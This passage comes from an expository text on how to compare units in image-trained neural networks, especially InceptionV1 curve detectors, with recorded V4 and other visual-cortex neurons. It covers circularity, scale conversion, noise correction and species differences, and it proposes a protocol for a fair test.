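predicted response = β₁h₁(image) + β₂h₂(image) + β₃h₃(image) + …

Each h is the response of one network unit at one position, and the fit to the recordings sets only the weights, β. When the researchers optimize an image to raise this sum, they can do so only by changing the units' responses. A curve in the finished image may therefore reflect the neuron's preference or the network's curve detectors. One of the three networks they used was GoogleNet, another name for InceptionV1. Comparing these images with InceptionV1's feature visualizations is partly circular, because InceptionV1's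 units influence both.

DeepTune fits 18 models to each neuron, using different networks, layers and fitting methods, but all three networks were trained on ImageNet. The models may therefore agree because of what ImageNet-trained networks have in common. The models also leave much of each neuron's behaviour unexplained. One typical model, built on the second layer of AlexNet, captured 30.3 per cent of the explainable variance on average.

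*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) models the human visual cortex using features from Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, because researchers cannot collect enough brain-imaging data to train such a network from scratch. It justifies this choice by the close resemblance between the representations in trained networks and those in the visual cortex. This is a reasonable way to build a good model, but because the model assumes this resemblance, the images it generates are weak evidence that the resemblance exists.

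The mouse study by Ding and colleagues avoids this problem because their model learned its features from the recordings. The model's optimized images also stayed much the same when they changed its architecture or the optimization method. The study is still linked to the image-trained networks, because the photographs they showed the mice came from ImageNet. The model could therefore learn only about preferences that those photographs bring out.

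Showing the optimized images to the animal answers part of the objection. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues proposed their images for future experiments of this kind. The later study of more than 1,200 V4 neurons, which also used the features of an ImageNet-trained network, did test its images. In one monkey, neurons responded more strongly to their optimized images than to the best photographs the model selected from 5,000. If the network's features had added a pattern the neuron did not prefer, the neuron should have responded weakly, so this test can reject a false preference. But it would miss a preferred pattern that the network has no features for, because the model would never generate it.

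Researchers could close this gap by fitting a second model that learns its features from the recordings and showing the same animal the images from both models. If both models produced a curve for the same neuron, the curve would be unlikely to come from the borrowed features.

### Turning pixels into degrees

A curve detector in InceptionV1 responds most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Physiologists measure size in degrees of visual angle, so comparing the two requires assuming how wide the image would appear to an animal. If the image is W degrees wide, the radius is 60/224 × W, or about 0.27W degrees.

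V4 receptive fields are larger at greater distances from the centre of gaze. Their diameter is commonly estimated as 1 degree plus 0.625 times that distance, or about 2.9 degrees for a field 3 degrees from the centre. The table converts the curve for several image widths. The last column uses the curvature scale of Pasupathy and Connor, on which 0 is a straight edge and 1 is a sharp point.

| Assumed image width | Radius of the curve | Curvature for this V4 neuron |
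|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.27° | 0.32 |
| 4° | 1.1° | 0.08 |
| 8° | 2.1° | 0.04 |
| 16° | 4.3° | 0.02 |

If the photograph is 4 degrees wide, the curve matches the largest disc among the silhouettes, which has a curvature of 0.08. If it is 8 degrees wide, a full circle with the curve's radius would be 4.3 degrees across, too large for the receptive field. V4 neurons most often preferred convex curvatures between 0.5 and 1. For the curve to reach 0.5, the photograph would have to be only 0.6 degrees wide, less than a third of the width of a thumb at arm's length.

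Scaling by receptive field avoids having to choose an image width. The filter sizes and pooling steps of InceptionV1 give its fifth-layer units a receptive field at most 91 pixels wide. The preferred radius is therefore about 1.3 times the receptive field's radius, which gives a curvature of 0.05. A unit usually responds mainly to the middle of its receptive field, and using this smaller effective field would lower the curvature further. Both methods place the curve detectors near the straight end of the V4 range, so a V4 neuron tuned to sharp points is a poor match for them.

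Leaving the scale free inflates the apparent similarity, because a researcher can try several image widths and keep the one that matches best. The modellers who scored networks on V1 properties tried four sizes for every network. To prevent this, researchers could set the scale with one measurement, such as receptive-field size, and judge the match on others. They should also compare units with neurons whose receptive fields lie at a similar distance from the centre of gaze, because receptive fields in the cortex grow with that distance, while those in a given network layer are the same size across the image.

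### Noise and firing rates

Noise in the recordings hides likeness. If a share n of the variance in a neuron's measured responses is noise, then approximately

measured correlation = true correlation × √(1 − n)

In the silhouette experiment, noise made up an average of 42 per cent of the response variance. Correcting for it raises the curvature formula's median correlation from 0.46 to about 0.60 (0.46/√0.58). For the DeepTune model built on AlexNet's second layer, the same kind of correction raises the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.52. These corrections are uncertain when each image is shown only a few times.

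Noise can also make a match look closer than it is. When a researcher searches thousands of units for the one that best fits a neuron, the chosen unit will partly fit the noise. Pospisil and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the unit on one part of the data and testing it on another. As a further safeguard, researchers could add noise to the units' responses, simulate the same number of repeats, and analyze units and neurons the same way.

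A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and its responses level off as the stimulus becomes stronger. A unit's response is also cut off at zero, but it has no upper limit. Drawn curves can raise a curve detector's response to 24 standard deviations above its average, and neurons have no equivalent of such a response. Comparing raw responses will therefore exaggerate the difference at the top of the range. Ranking the stimuli by response, separately for units and neurons, corrects most of this.

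A neuron that hardly fires at rest cannot show inhibition because its firing rate can hardly drop, but researchers can read a unit's value before the cutoff and see how strongly a stimulus suppresses it. A fair comparison would use the unit's value after the cutoff, or measure the neuron's suppression by adding a non-preferred stimulus to one that excites it.

### Time, feedback and the state of the animal

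Pospisil and colleagues note that AlexNet lacks a retina with a fovea, a geniculate nucleus, feedback from higher areas, separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, and spikes. A network like AlexNet produces one number per unit for each image, whereas a neuron's response unfolds over time. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues needed the nine most recent video frames, going back 134 milliseconds, to predict a V4 neuron's firing. Pasupathy and Connor showed each silhouette for half a second, long enough for signals to return from later areas and change the response. Averaging over that whole period will probably make V4 look less like a network without feedback than counting only the first spikes would, so experimenters could report the match separately for early and late spikes.

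Anaesthesia weakens the signals that return from higher areas, so a match in an anaesthetised animal may overstate how closely the awake cortex resembles a feedforward network. Anaesthesia probably affects the shapes of V1 simple-cell receptive fields less than it affects responses in V4 or inferotemporal cortex. Repeating some of the measurements in an awake animal would show how large the effect is.

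Awake animals move their eyes, and even a fixating monkey's gaze drifts slightly. These movements shift the image on the retina, which blurs a map of the receptive field and can make a neuron seem more tolerant of shifts than it is. This bias makes simple cells look more like complex cells, and neurons in early visual areas more like units from deeper network layers. Ding and colleagues checked for it by comparing models fitted to trials with different amounts of eye movement. Researchers can also shift the network's input images by the recorded eye movements, so that the units receive the same shifting input as the neurons.

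Comparisons in this field use data from mice, cats, macaques and people. This breadth is useful, but it also makes chance matches more likely. If a researcher looks for a counterpart to a network feature in all four species and reports only the one that matched, the result is weaker evidence than a match in a species named beforehand. Mice also see more coarsely than macaques, so researchers need to express spatial frequency relative to each species' own range, and they should choose the conversion before they see the results.

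### A protocol for a fair test

The comparison by Pospisil and colleagues is the closest to a fair test so far because it used shared stimuli, included an untrained control and corrected for noise. A fuller test of curve tuning in V4, for example, could proceed as follows.

1. Name the species, the cortical area, the network layers and the properties to compare before collecting any data, and state how large a difference would count as a mismatch.
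2. Use one stimulus set for both sides, with silhouettes, drawn curves in every direction and photographs. Show the shapes both lighter and darker than the background.
3. Draw units at random from each layer and record every neuron that the probe isolates. Apply the same exclusion rule to units and neurons, and report how many of each it removes.
4. Map each receptive field with the same small dots in the network and the animal, and scale the shapes to fit.
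5. Repeat the network tests on several copies trained from different starting weights, on untrained copies, and on copies whose trained weights have been shuffled.
6. Repeat each image often enough to estimate the noise in the neurons, and add similar noise to the units. Then compare neurons from two animals with each other. The difference between them is a benchmark for the difference between units and neurons.
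7. Compare the full distributions of preferred curvature, preferred direction and tolerance to shifts, not only their averages or best cases.

The last step needs large samples. One standard test measures the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. With 109 neurons and 480 units, that gap has to exceed about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If 50 per cent of the neurons but only 38 per cent of the units preferred sharp curvature, the test could easily miss the difference. A finding of no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the two groups match, unless the sample of neurons were much larger.

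Units that pass could be given harder tests. Pospisil and colleagues suggest checking for four properties that physiologists have found in curvature-tuned V4 neurons. These neurons tolerate some change in the size of a shape, keep their preference across colours, and still respond when something covers certain parts of the shape. They also respond less to contours that arise only because one object hides part of another. Few ordinary edge or texture units in a network would be likely to have all four properties by chance.

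Much of this work needs no new animals, because the recordings of the 109 neurons already exist and researchers can run random sampling, receptive-field scaling and all the network controls on a computer.
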